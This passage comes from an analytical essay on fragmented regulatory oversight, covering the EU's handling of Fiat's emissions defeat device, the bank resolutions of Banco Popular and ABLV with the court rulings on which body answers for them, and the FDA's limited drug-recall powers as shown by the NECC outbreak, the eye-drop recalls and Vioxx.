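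In September 2016, Germany asked the Commission to mediate. The Commission examined Germany's test results and Italy's technical information, but as a mediator it could not order a recall. Germany wanted recalls of the Fiat 500, the Doblò and the Jeep Renegade, according to ANSA's *Berlin wants 500, Doblò, Jeep-Renegade FCA recalls* (2017). On 16 January 2017, a spokesperson said the Commission had "repeatedly asked Italy" for convincing answers and that time was running out.

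On 17 May, eight months after Germany's request, the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Italy. It said Fiat Chrysler had not sufficiently justified the technical need for the device, and therefore its legality. Italy's transport minister, Graziano Delrio, had asked for a delay, and objected that after the mediation ended "we did not receive any request for further information", as RTÉ reported. His statement and the spokesperson's are good evidence of blame-shifting, because each side publicly blamed the other for the missing answers. Both statements could still be true, since the spokesperson was describing the mediation and Delrio the time after it.

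On 2 December 2021, the Commission sent Italy a reasoned opinion, the last formal warning before it can take a country to court. This was the Commission's next formal step that is easy to trace, and it came more than four and a half years after the case opened and over five years after Germany requested mediation. By then Italy had ordered a compulsory recall of the cars but had still not applied its penalties, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, European Commission asks for application of rules on penalties*.

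The mechanism is close to the one Scharpf described. While the two countries disagreed, the approval stayed in force and the cars stayed on the road. An infringement procedure could put pressure on Italy, but it could not by itself change the software in the Fiats.

### The parliamentary inquiry

The European Parliament set up its inquiry committee in December 2015. The committee heard 64 witnesses and published its conclusions in March 2017. It distinguished breaches of EU law from maladministration, meaning poor or failed administration such as avoidable delay or negligence.

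Gieseke and Gerbrandy's report finds that member states broke the law by failing to enforce the ban on defeat devices and to organise reliable checks on cars already sold. It finds that most also committed maladministration by not investigating the gap between laboratory and road emissions. The Commission had no duty to search for defeat devices itself, but it did have to oversee the member states. The committee found that the Commission committed maladministration by neither investigating nor asking national authorities to investigate, and by not making sure its scientists' concerns reached senior officials. It rejected the Commission's argument that there was no sign of defeat devices to pursue, reasoning that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought".

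In its reply, *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution of 4 April 2017* (2017), the European Commission maintained that the Joint Research Centre's reports of 2011 and 2013 had raised no specific concerns about defeat devices. It added that such concerns would have led to further research. This defence is reasonable for the 2011 report, which was about test methods, but weaker for the 2013 report, which mentioned the possible "use of defeat strategies under normal conditions of use". The reply does not address the e-mail of April 2012, which was much more specific than either report. The Commission said that it was reviewing whether its internal communication could be improved.

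Member states and their authorities responded that the roller test was the only requirement a car had to pass, that they had no method for finding defeat devices, and that a reliable road test takes years to develop. Some also complained that the exceptions to the ban were unclear. In June 2016, the Commission and most governments in the Council, where member states' ministers meet, disagreed and blamed poor national enforcement. Meanwhile, national authorities were waiting for Commission guidance on the exceptions, which it published in January 2017. No government had asked for clarification before the scandal, which weakens the complaint that the rules were unclear.

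The inquiry had its own weaknesses. It could not compel witnesses to attend, and a former industry commissioner, Günter Verheugen, agreed to appear only after four months of political and media pressure. The committee accused the Commission of deliberately obstructing and delaying its requests for documents. The Commission replied that it had worked as fast as it could while consulting third parties and protecting confidential material. As the committee noted, its mandate also covered the Commission and the member states but not Parliament, although Parliament had helped to pass the 2007 law that kept the old laboratory test in use.

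National authorities could have punished carmakers without waiting for any inquiry. By the time the committee reported, none had fined a carmaker over defeat devices or withdrawn an approval. In December 2016, the Commission opened infringement proceedings against seven member states, including all four that had approved Volkswagen Group cars.

### New powers since 2020

The Commission began work on reforming type approval in 2010 and sped it up after the scandal. The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which has applied since 1 September 2020. A single national authority still approves each model, but it no longer has sole effective control afterwards. The Commission can test cars itself, trigger recalls across the EU and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per car, according to EUbusiness' *New car type-approval rules in force across Europe* (2020).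 National authorities can also order recalls of cars that another country approved, so Germany would not have had to wait for Italy if the Fiat dispute had begun in 2021.

The maximum fine for the 8.5 million Volkswagens recalled in Europe would be €255 billion. No carmaker could pay that, so the size of the fines the Commission is willing to impose matters more than the maximum. The Commission also needed detailed rules for calculating and collecting fines, which came only with a further regulation in 2022.

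The Joint Research Centre's role has changed more visibly. In *Joint Research Centre 2017 light-duty vehicles emissions testing*, Clairotte, Valverde and colleagues (2018) present the centre's tests as a contribution to policing the market. The centre had expressly said that its earlier studies were not meant as one. Scientists who know that their results may lead to a recall have a reason to record the car's model, check its condition and make sure that somebody responsible reads the report.

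There appears to be no public count of the recalls and fines the Commission has ordered up to 2026, so it is unclear how often it has used its powers. A low number could mean that the threat of these penalties deters carmakers from breaking the rules, or that the Commission is reluctant to impose them. A regularly published list of cars tested, faults found and action taken would help to show which explanation is right. In December 2025, the Commission proposed amending the regulation again, this time to simplify technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles.

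## Failing banks in the EU

Italy and the Commission had no legal deadline for deciding about Fiat's software, and they took years. Decisions about a failing bank are far more urgent, because depositors who suspect that it will run out of money withdraw theirs, which can make the bank collapse within days. EU law splits the decision on a large failing bank between several bodies but gives some of them deadlines in hours. In June 2017, this process led to the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in under two days. Eight months later, the Luxembourg subsidiary of the Latvian bank ABLV was officially failing, but nobody was clearly obliged to close it.

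### The chain and its deadlines

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the significant banks in the banking union, which consists of the euro countries and any other EU members that choose to join. If the ECB finds that one of these banks is failing or likely to fail, the case passes to the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency. The SRB can put the bank into resolution. Public authorities then sell or restructure the bank, at the expense of its owners and some of its creditors, so that its essential services continue.

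A bank can be put into resolution only if it is failing or likely to fail, no other available measure would prevent the failure, and resolution is necessary in the public interest. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out most of the deadlines in a June 2024 judgment, and its *Monthly case law digest* (2026) gives the deadline for the ECB.

| Step | Body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Find that the bank is failing or likely to fail | ECB, after consulting the SRB | Three days, if the SRB has said that it intends to make the finding itself |
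| Adopt a resolution scheme and send it to the Commission | SRB | Immediately after adoption |
| Propose that the Council object, over the public interest or the use of the common resolution fund | Commission | 12 hours after the SRB sends the scheme |
| Approve the scheme or object to it | Commission and, where relevant, the Council | 24 hours after the SRB sends the scheme |
| Amend the scheme after an objection | SRB | 8 hours |

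National authorities then carry out the scheme. Even if the Commission objected at the last moment, the SRB would have to finish an amended version within 32 hours of sending the first.

Deadlines this short are reasonable only because the Commission can learn of the case before the scheme arrives. A Commission representative attends the SRB's meetings as a permanent observer with access to all documents, and the SRB must tell the Commission about any preparations for a resolution. Most of the transmission delay can therefore be over before the 24 hours begin.

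A scheme that the Commission has approved goes ahead unless the Council objects within a day, so a government that dislikes it has to get the Council to object in that time. This also differs from Scharpf's joint-decision trap, where failure to agree keeps the old policy in force.

Another weakness is that a supervisor may be slow to declare a bank failing, because people will ask why it did not act sooner. The SRB can address this by making the first finding itself if the ECB does nothing for three days after the SRB announces its intention to do so. This is a useful emergency power, but three days is a long time in a bank run, and the SRB must already know enough about the bank to suspect that the ECB is waiting too long. The deadlines set in hours do not help anyone notice the trouble earlier.

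The Commission is part of the chain more because of constitutional law than because of its knowledge of banking. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that EU institutions cannot delegate wide discretion over policy to other bodies. Resolving a bank requires weighing financial stability against national budgets and the interests of shareholders and creditors. An institution established by the EU treaties must therefore make the final judgement, and the SRB is not one. The Commission's involvement adds a step, but the deadline limits the delay.

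### Banco Popular, 6 to 7 June 2017

On 6 June 2017, the ECB found that Banco Popular was failing or likely to fail. According to the ECB (2017), the bank's liquidity, meaning the money it could raise quickly to pay people, had fallen so much in the preceding days that the bank would soon have been unable to pay its debts. The ECB notified the SRB the same day.

On Wednesday 7 June, the SRB adopted a resolution scheme that transferred all of Popular's shares and capital instruments to a larger Spanish bank, Santander. *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246 of 7 June 2017 endorsing the resolution scheme* (2017) endorsed the scheme without changes that same day, within the 24 hours the European Commission had. Spain's resolution authority, FROB, also carried out the sale that day, and FROB (2017) said the sale had no impact on public finances. The SRB (2017) announced that Popular would operate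 normally as part of Santander with immediate effect.

Detection and arrival thus both fell on 6 June, and decision and effect both fell on 7 June, so each of the three delays lasted less than two days. In the Fiat dispute, Germany waited eight months just for the Commission to move from mediation to formal proceedings.

The comparison makes the banking rules look slightly better than they are. Santander could hardly have decided to buy a large bank without examining it first, so some of the work must have come before the ECB's finding. FROB, which carried out the scheme, also already represented Spain on the SRB, which wrote it. The deadlines worked because the participants had prepared, and they would be much harder to meet if a bank collapsed without warning or had no willing buyer.

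The process moved so quickly that there was little time for a second opinion. In its decision, the Commission said it agreed with the scheme, and in particular with the SRB's reasons for thinking resolution necessary in the public interest. The decision reads more like an approval than a separate analysis. Meanwhile, the SRB announced that it and FROB had decided the sale was in the public interest. It took investors who lost money years to find out which of these bodies they should have sued.

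### ABLV, February to March 2018

On 13 February 2018, the US Treasury announced a proposal to designate the Latvian bank ABLV an institution of primary money laundering concern. The proposal alone stopped ABLV from making payments in dollars. The ECB asked the Latvian and Luxembourg authorities to suspend payments by the parent bank and its Luxembourg subsidiary, and on 23 February it found that both were failing or likely to fail. The SRB agreed the same day, but decided that resolving either bank was not necessary in the public interest.

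The first part of the chain was again fast, with the SRB deciding ten days after the American announcement. But a decision against resolution ends the EU procedure without going to the Commission or the Council. National law then applies, with none of the EU deadlines.

In March, a Luxembourg court refused to liquidate the subsidiary, which the ECB had declared failing or likely to fail and the SRB had declined to resolve. All three decisions can be correct, because each body applied a different test. The ECB may act on a forecast, while a national insolvency law may require that the bank already be unable to pay. *The resolution of Banco Popular* (Mesnard, Margerit and Magnus, 2017) explains that the ECB's finding on that bank was also a forecast. It did not lead to conflicting decisions, because a forecast is sufficient for resolution and no insolvency court had to agree.

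The EU first tried to close this gap in 2019, with Article 32b of its bank recovery directive. The article requires member states to ensure the orderly winding up of a failing bank whose resolution would not be in the public interest. This obligation falls on the member state as a whole, and the article does not specify which authority must act, or when.

Commission staff found the article insufficient four years later. *Commission services' note on amendments to Article 32b BRRD* (2023) warns of "limbo" and says it was still unclear whether national law would prevent a standstill when a bank was only likely to fail, which national procedures counted as winding up, and how soon the bank had to leave the market.

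The Commission proposed that a national authority should have the power to start winding up a failing bank without delay, and that the bank should leave the market within a reasonable time, a much looser limit than 24 hours. The ECB's finding would be sufficient grounds for withdrawing the bank's licence if nothing else could prevent its failure and resolution was not in the public interest. Withdrawal would be sufficient grounds for winding the bank up. These changes would have removed the mismatch between legal tests that could leave a bank in limbo. But the note says that withdrawing the licence would not start the winding up automatically. The proposal gave authorities powers where they had lacked them, but still relied on them to act.

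The EU adopted a wider reform of its rules for failing banks on 30 March 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the new regulation entered into force on 10 May, but most of it applies only from 11 May 2028. One of its recitals, published on EUR-Lex, describes a failing bank being wound up under national law as "ultimately heading towards market exit". A recital explains a law's purpose but cannot by itself require a court in Luxembourg to close a bank.

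The reform may help more by reducing the number of banks that reach this point. The European Parliament's *Early intervention measures, conditions for resolution and funding of resolution action (BRRD3)* explains that authorities will be able to use deposit guarantee funds to help pay for transferring a smaller failing bank to a buyer. More banks could then go through resolution, which has deadlines, and fewer would depend on national insolvency law. The problem is therefore smaller, but it is too early to call it solved because the new rules do not yet apply and have not been tested on a bank like ABLV's subsidiary.

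### Which body answers in court

Composite procedures, in which national and EU authorities share one decision, are also common outside banking. The EU uses them for genetically modified crops, medicines, fish farming and much else because they allow common rules without moving all the power to Brussels. Brito Bastos (2020), in *An Administrative Crack in the EU's Rule of Law*, distinguishes them by what the national authority contributes. Occasionally the authority's decision binds the EU body, but more often the authority takes a provisional measure, proposes a draft or merely forwards the file.

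National courts still review the decisions of national authorities, and EU courts review those of EU authorities. Someone who objects to a composite decision, to which both kinds of authority contributed, may therefore have trouble finding a court that can examine all of it. The Court of Justice has dealt with this case by case, mainly by asking which authority had discretion over the outcome.

In *Borelli* (C-97/91), decided in 1992, an Italian olive oil company applied for EU money to build a mill. The region of Liguria gave an unfavourable opinion, which obliged the Commission to refuse. The company sued the Commission, arguing that the opinion was unlawful. The Court held that it could not review a national authority's act, even as part of a case against the Commission. National courts therefore had to let applicants challenge such a binding opinion on the same terms as any final decision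 by that authority. The region, which had in effect made the decision, thus remained responsible for it.

Under a later case, *Jeanningros*, the national lawsuit must continue even if the EU body has already decided. If the national court finds the opinion unlawful, the EU body should revoke its own decision. But national courts have no formal channel for telling the Commission about such judgments, so a claimant could win in national court without the Commission knowing.

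*Berlusconi and Fininvest* (C-219/17), decided in 2018, dealt with the more common case of a national proposal that does not bind the EU body. Silvio Berlusconi, a former Italian prime minister, had a large enough stake in a bank to require approval. The Bank of Italy proposed that the ECB oppose the holding because Berlusconi's conviction for tax fraud meant he no longer met the good-reputation requirement. The ECB made its own assessment and agreed.

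The Court held that only the EU courts, not Italian ones, could review the ECB's decision and the Bank of Italy's proposal. As Brito Bastos explains, the Court relied on the duty of loyal cooperation between the EU and its member states, because a national judgment on the proposal could obstruct a decision that belonged to the ECB. The ruling makes the ECB answer for the whole procedure, including the Bank of Italy's proposal.

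ABLV and its fellow claimants then sought the annulment of the ECB's findings of 23 February 2018, which had started the process. In *ABLV Bank and Others v ECB* (C-551/19 P), decided in 2021, the Court upheld the rejection of their claims as inadmissible, because the findings were only preparatory to the SRB's decision. The ECB therefore did not have to defend its findings in a separate action, although the announcement that a bank is failing may matter more to its customers than anything that follows.

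The Banco Popular litigation raised the harder question of whom to sue, because the SRB had written the resolution scheme and the Commission had approved it. A Spanish foundation and another investor sued only the SRB. In 2022 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, accepted that they could sue the SRB alone but rejected their arguments. It dismissed four related actions on the same day (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme*, 2022).

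The Commission appealed, even though the claimants had already lost, and won in *Commission v SRB* (C-551/22 P) in June 2024. The Court of Justice held that the SRB's scheme had no binding legal effect until the Commission approved it, so legal challenges had to be brought against the Commission rather than the SRB. Studies of blame-shifting rarely find an institution seeking to be the one sued, but the Commission benefited from the ruling because it confirmed that the Commission had the final say.

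The ruling meant that the two claimants had sued the wrong body seven years earlier, and the normal time limit for suing the right one is about two months. Future claimants are better off because they can sue the Commission and challenge the SRB's reasoning in the same case. The Court treats the Commission as having adopted that reasoning, so the Commission cannot defend itself by saying that it only signed what the SRB had written. It must defend technical work that it had at most a day to approve formally, while the agency that did the work is no longer the defendant.

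The SRB needs the Commission's approval only when there is a resolution scheme to approve. In *ABLV Bank v SRB* (C-602/22 P), decided in December 2025, the bank argued that the SRB had no power to issue a formal decision against resolution. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. Such a decision commits no money and imposes no measures, so it involves less discretion and does not need the Commission's approval. The SRB welcomed the ruling, which gives it clear authority to decide on its own to leave a failing bank to national law, even where that law may not close the bank.

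A court may reject a challenge as inadmissible even when the claimant sues the right defendant. In *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), the Court of Justice held that both of Sberbank of Russia's claims over another resolution were inadmissible, because it treated the SRB's scheme as preparatory and found that the Commission's approval did not directly concern the bank.

### What no court can review

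The *Berlusconi* ruling has a side effect that Brito Bastos calls a crack in the EU's rule of law. Suppose Italian law required five committee members to vote on a proposal to the ECB, and only three turned up. An Italian court would know how to deal with this but is not allowed to hear the case, and the EU courts, which can hear it, have no jurisdiction to apply Italian law. The same difficulty arises with national rules on conflicts of interest or compulsory advice, and with national rights that go further than EU law.

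The EU courts' answer covers part of the gap. They can test a national authority's preparatory step against principles of EU law, such as the right to be heard, and annul the final EU decision if the step breached one. Many serious faults in a national procedure will also breach one of these principles. But if a rule on the preparatory step exists only in national law, no judge can enforce it, even if the legislature wrote it to protect people from its own officials.

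Eliantonio (2023), in *Access to Justice in Composite Procedures for the Implementation of EU Law*, points out that the order of the steps affects how courts can review them. If an EU body acts first and a national authority completes the procedure, a national court can ask the Court of Justice whether the EU step was valid. The EU courts have no equivalent way to ask a national court about an earlier national step. There is also no such mechanism for procedures that involve only national authorities, such as those for cross-border data protection, where the courts of one country would be judging the officials of another.

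Some participants are also hard to assign to any level. Eliantonio gives the example of a group of national representatives that tries to settle disputes between countries over approving medicines. It is not an EU body that can be sued in the EU courts, and it does not belong to any member state whose courts could hear the case instead. When inspectors from the ECB and a national authority search a bank together, a claimant may have to work out whose inspector took a document to know where to complain.

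*Multi-Jurisdictional Composite Procedures* (Hofmann, 2019) likewise finds that problems of review and accountability persist despite the Court's growing attention to them, and argues for a more coherent approach that would preserve cooperation without sacrificing individual rights. Brito Bastos thinks only a treaty change could close the gap completely, by letting the EU courts apply national law or perhaps by letting them refer questions to national courts through a "reverse" request. Since governments are unlikely to agree to this soon, Brito Bastos suggests looking at remedies outside the courts.

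A reverse request would make lawsuits longer, but it need not delay a rescue. Santander owned Banco Popular throughout the years investors spent challenging the sale. An urgent decision can take effect at once and still face a full review later, provided the law names a body to defend it and a court that can examine every step.

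## Unsafe drugs in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs a company's cooperation to recall most drugs, even ones that are killing people, whereas EU authorities can sell a failing bank overnight without its owners' consent. The FDA also shares oversight of pharmacies with the states. For years, the FDA staff who studied the side effects of drugs already on sale could only advise the office that had approved those drugs.

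### What the FDA can order

The FDA can order recalls of medical devices and biologics (medicines made from living material, such as vaccines). It can only request recalls of other drugs, as the agency confirmed to Brennan (2017) in *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA's Arsenal*. In October 2018, Congress added an exception for controlled substances such as opioids. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances*, allows a recall order only if there is a "reasonable probability" that the drug would cause death or serious harm to health. The FDA can therefore order a recall of contaminated morphine but can only request a recall of a contaminated steroid, even if both are equally dangerous.

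The FDA has several substitutes for a recall order, each with drawbacks. It can warn the public, but some people won't hear the warning. It can stop a foreign company's products at the border, but this doesn't remove stock already in the country. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Four things Congress should do for patient safety* (2026) says that dangerous imports too often go back to the shipper, who can try to import them again. The FDA can also go to court to have stock seized or a company's operations stopped.

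Finally, the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, but it must first give the company notice and the chance of a hearing. If a drug is an imminent hazard, the government can suspend approval immediately. By 2006 it had done so only once, in 1977, for the diabetes drug phenformin, according to *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Neither power applies to medicines that pharmacies mix themselves, because those have no FDA approval.

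### Ten years of warnings about one pharmacy

Compounding pharmacies mix medicines to order, such as a liquid version of a tablet for a child who can't swallow pills. State boards license and inspect these pharmacies, while the FDA oversees drug manufacturers. The New England Compounding Center (NECC), in Framingham, Massachusetts, was licensed as a pharmacy but came to operate like a manufacturer, shipping large batches of drugs to clinics across the country without prescriptions for individual patients.

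The House Energy and Commerce Committee staff memorandum *Hearing on "The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak"* (2012) reconstructs NECC's history from the files of the Massachusetts pharmacy board and the FDA. The board licensed NECC in 1998. Before the 2012 outbreak, the board investigated at least twelve complaints about the company or its chief pharmacist, Barry Cadden, and the FDA carried out three series of inspections.

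In April 2002, the FDA and the board inspected NECC after patients reacted badly to one of its steroid injections. On the second day, Cadden refused to hand over more records unless the investigators named the batch they were interested in. FDA headquarters had told them not to name it, so the inquiry stalled. That July, two patients in Rochester, New York, developed meningitis-like symptoms after injections of methylprednisolone acetate, another NECC steroid and the one that caused the outbreak ten years later. The hospital found bacteria in its vials, and an FDA laboratory found them in 4 of 14 vials from a different batch.

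Officials from the FDA and the board met on 5 February 2003 to decide what to do. The FDA warned of "the potential for serious public health consequences" if NECC did not improve its sterile products. But the officials agreed that NECC was a compounder and that the state was better placed to act. The FDA's lead investigator and a supervisor recommended stopping NECC's production until it could make its drugs reliably. They also recommended seeking a court injunction if the state would not act, but the FDA never sought one.

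The board took until October 2004 to propose a formal reprimand and three years' probation. NECC's lawyer objected that a reprimand could be fatal to the business because it would affect NECC's licences in 42 other states. The board refused to change the terms and threatened a hearing, but there is no record that it held one. In January 2006 the board settled for one year's probation, which NECC could avoid by satisfying outside auditors. A reprimand would probably have alerted the other states, so the milder settlement also left them less informed.

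The auditors first found "numerous significant gaps" and later reported significant improvement, but still wanted NECC to redesign a room where it made sterile drugs. The board apparently never sent their report to the FDA. In December 2006, the FDA sent NECC a warning letter about inspections it had made 26 months earlier. NECC disputed the agency's authority, and the FDA took almost 22 months to reply. It apologised for the delay and promised to check NECC's work in a future inspection, but did not inspect the company again until the outbreak. In 2011, FDA lawyers recommended halting inspections of compounding pharmacies because of doubts about the agency's authority, according to Fox News' *FDA had many complaints on Massachusetts pharmacy, report says*.

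Colorado's pharmacy board ordered NECC in April 2011 to stop distributing drugs illegally in the state. The FDA's Denver and New England offices exchanged e-mails about the problem, but apparently nobody told Massachusetts. In July 2012, a Colorado inspector found more NECC products and wrote directly to the Massachusetts board's director, James Coffey. Coffey promised a reply and forwarded the complaint to the board's lawyer and several past NECC inspectors, but did not order an investigation. As with the warning signs missed inside OpenAI, the evidence reached people who could have understood it but did not reach the leaders above them. The state health department's leadership learned of the complaint only after the outbreak, while officials were collecting documents for Congress.

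NECC made the contaminated steroid between 21 May and 10 August 2012, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012). Colorado's complaint arrived on 26 July. A very quick response might have stopped some of the production, but this is far from certain because the complaint was about missing prescriptions, not contamination. The regulators had a better opportunity from 2003 to 2006, when both had laboratory evidence that NECC's injections were unsafe.

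### From one patient to a national recall

On 18 September 2012, April Pettit, a doctor at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, told the Tennessee health department about a patient who had developed fungal meningitis after a steroid injection near the spine. Marion Kainer, who ran the department's programme on infections caught in healthcare, began to investigate. At a hearing recorded in the Senate HELP Committee's *Pharmacy Compounding* (2015), Senator Mike Enzi thanked Kainer and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, for acting on a single case.

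| Date in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 September | Tennessee informs the CDC |
| 24 September | Tennessee tells Massachusetts that six patients at one Nashville clinic fell ill after injections of NECC's steroid |
| 25 September | The CDC informs the FDA. Massachusetts arranges a call with the agencies and NECC's owners, who hand over their customer lists |
| 26 September | NECC recalls three batches, and state and FDA inspectors enter its premises |
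| 3 October | NECC gives up its licence at the board's request and agrees to recall all products meant for injection near the spine or brain |
| 4 October | The FDA and Massachusetts confirm fungus in a vial. The FDA and CDC advise health workers to stop using anything from NECC |
| 6 October | NECC recalls all its products |
| 16 October | FDA criminal investigators and local authorities raid NECC |

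The first recall came eight days after Pettit's report, even though the warning had to pass through two states and two federal agencies. By then more than 14,000 patients had received an injection from the suspect batches. NECC had shipped 17,676 doses to 23 states. The CDC eventually counted 753 cases and 64 deaths.

NECC had the earliest evidence. Its own checks found excessive bacteria and mould in its clean rooms between January and September 2012, but it did not investigate. FDA inspectors examined 321 vials from one suspect batch and saw greenish black matter in 83 of them with the naked eye. All 50 vials that the FDA sent to a laboratory were contaminated.

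The lack of power to order recalls made little difference that September, because NECC's owners had little to gain by refusing once patients were dying, and they agreed to everything the regulators asked. The regulators' failure came years earlier, when the company was still resisting and neither regulator wanted to force it to stop production.

### What the regulators told Congress

At a House hearing on 14 November 2012, FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg said the agency had limited authority over NECC because it was a compounding pharmacy, which the state board regulates (Managed Healthcare Executive, *FDA commissioner says FDA has limited authority over compounding pharmacies*). In a statement to the Senate, the FDA also said the board had "primary oversight responsibility". Lauren Smith, the interim head of the Massachusetts health department, told the House that a patchwork of state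 rules was "not enough" and asked Congress for stronger federal oversight (Claims Journal, 2012).

Each regulator pointed to the other's level of government, though neither simply accused the other of failing. Smith had also dismissed Coffey and put the board's lawyer on leave, going further than most bodies do when they shift blame. The following April, Hamburg said she regretted that the FDA had not been more aggressive.

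The FDA's defence was partly sound, because Congress had passed a law on compounding in 1997 and courts disagreed about how much of it still applied. But Enzi pointed out that the FDA had claimed clear authority over this kind of conduct, including in its 2006 letter threatening NECC. Hamburg later explained, more convincingly, that the FDA had held back because it feared the pharmacies would sue, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requests Additional Authority Over Compounders* (2013).

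The Massachusetts board had less excuse, since it could suspend or revoke a licence. It may also have been too close to the company. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2014), Representative Edward Markey states that Cadden was appointed in 2002 to a state task force developing new rules for compounding pharmacies.

Congress passed the Compounding Quality Act in November 2013. It removed the part of the 1997 law that had caused confusion in the courts, and left oversight of pharmacies that mix drugs for individual patients mainly to the states. It also created a new kind of business, the outsourcing facility, which may ship sterile drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions. In return, the facility must register with the FDA, accept its inspections, meet manufacturing standards and report serious side effects.

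The 2013 law also requires the FDA to notify state boards when another board raises concerns about a compounding pharmacy. If that rule had applied in 2011, Massachusetts should have heard about Colorado's complaint more than a year before the outbreak. But registration as an outsourcing facility is voluntary. A company that ships in bulk with only a pharmacy licence still answers mainly to its state board until someone notices the bulk shipments. Congress also did not give the FDA a general power to order drug recalls.

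### Eye drops and the speed of voluntary recalls

The usual argument against giving the FDA that power is that companies nearly always cooperate, and quickly. Good evidence supports this. GAO counted ten drugs withdrawn for safety reasons between 2000 and early 2006, all voluntarily. NECC recalled the suspect steroid a day after regulators called. Companies have strong reasons to agree, because refusing risks lawsuits, bad publicity and a court case with the FDA.

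In January 2023, the CDC warned people to stop using a brand of artificial tears after tracing an outbreak of drug-resistant bacteria to it. The maker, Global Pharma Healthcare in India, began a recall on 2 February. The CDC counted 81 patients in 18 states, of whom four died and at least 14 lost vision. The infections went back to May 2022. Most of the delay came before anyone had connected patients in different states with the same product, so a power to order recalls could have saved days at most.

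In October, FDA investigators found bacteria in production areas at another Indian factory, run by Kilitch Healthcare. The FDA recommended a recall on 25 October and warned the public two days later. Large retailers such as CVS and Target began removing the drops, but Kilitch did not announce a recall until 15 November, three weeks after the FDA's recommendation. In the meantime, the public warning achieved much of what a recall would have, but it was less likely to reach people who already had the drops at home or bought them from smaller shops.

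Representative Frank Pallone later asked Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre, why the agency could not order such recalls, and she replied that it lacked the authority. The Coalition for Prosperous America's account of the exchange, *FDA official laments to Congress*, attributes vision loss and a death to the drops recalled in November, but both came from the earlier outbreak. When the FDA issued its October warning, it had received no reports of eye infections from Kilitch's products.

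Recall times also leave out the period when regulators are still deciding what they can persuade a company to do. At the meeting in February 2003, seven weeks after inspectors had last taken samples, officials were discussing how to get a faulty batch of NECC's betamethasone, another steroid, off the market. The officials considered seizing the batch or issuing a press release before NECC agreed to a recall. The power to order a recall might have shortened that discussion, even if the FDA had never used it. This is close to Scharpf's view that joint systems work better when somebody could decide alone.

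Congress has repeatedly considered letting the FDA order drug recalls. Industry lobbyists blocked the proposal in 2012, and a House committee approved it in July 2020 as part of a budget bill, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Would Get Mandatory Recall Authority For Drugs*. The latest attempt is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 18 March, which would extend the FDA's recall power over controlled substances to all drugs. In May the bill was still with a House committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 7980 (119th) Legislative Design*. Other FDA bills advanced that summer, with faster approval of generic and over-the-counter drugs a recurring theme, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026).

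### Vioxx and the office that could only advise

Responsibility for the painkiller Vioxx was divided within the FDA. The Office of New Drugs approved medicines and decided what to do if they later proved dangerous. The Office of Drug Safety studied side effects and gave advice. In 2005 the Office of New Drugs had 715 staff and the Office of Drug Safety had 106.

The FDA approved Merck's drug Vioxx in May 1999. In June 2000, Merck gave the agency the results of a trial with about 8,000 patients. Those taking Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller, naproxen, according to CBS News. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. In PBS's *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock*, Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later said there was "very little evidence" for this. But the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show how much of the difference came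 from Vioxx.

The FDA put the findings on Vioxx's label in April 2002, 22 months after receiving them. It had no explicit power to require a new label, so it had to negotiate with Merck. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, told senators that Merck had "rejected many of our proposals" and that the FDA had rejected many of Merck's (*F.D.A. Official Admits 'Lapses' on Vioxx*, The New York Times, 2005).

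Meanwhile, David Graham, a scientist in the safety office, worked with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente on a study of patients' records that took nearly three years. Compared with patients on Celebrex, a rival drug, those on high doses of Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and those on low doses had 1.5 times the risk. Graham planned to tell a conference in August 2004 that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) told senators that managers pressured him to change this conclusion and threatened to block the presentation.

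Kweder (2004), in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, gave the same committee a different account. She said that reviewers had questioned the study's design and that Graham had revised the conclusions "voluntarily". The two witnesses agreed that colleagues objected and that the conclusions changed, but disagreed about whether this was scientific review or coercion. Both are plausible descriptions of comments from an office that had approved the drug and had the final say over it.

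Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after one of its own trials found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes than with a placebo. Graham testified that eight days before the withdrawal, FDA managers had seen no remaining safety problem with Vioxx. Kweder credited the FDA with requiring the long-term trials that settled the question. Using the risks found in Merck's trials, Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. An estimate from the Kaiser study was nearly 28,000.

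Graham objected mainly that an office that has approved a drug is reluctant to find fault with it, and that the FDA treated a drug as safe until there was 95% certainty that it was not. Such certainty often requires studies too large to carry out. However, the approving office knew more about a drug's benefits and about what patients would take instead. The safety office was also not always quicker to identify risks. GAO notes that in 2001 the safety office's staff concluded that side-effect reports were not enough to establish that Vioxx caused heart problems. Giving that office the final decision might have changed little in 2001 but could have mattered in 2004.

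GAO examined how the two offices had handled four other drugs and found no clear criteria for deciding when a risk justified action. Safety staff said some of their reports disappeared into a "black hole" at the approving office. Their managers could not tell GAO what actions the staff had recommended in 2004, because nobody was keeping track. It was therefore impossible to know how many warnings the FDA had rejected for good reasons and how many it had forgotten.

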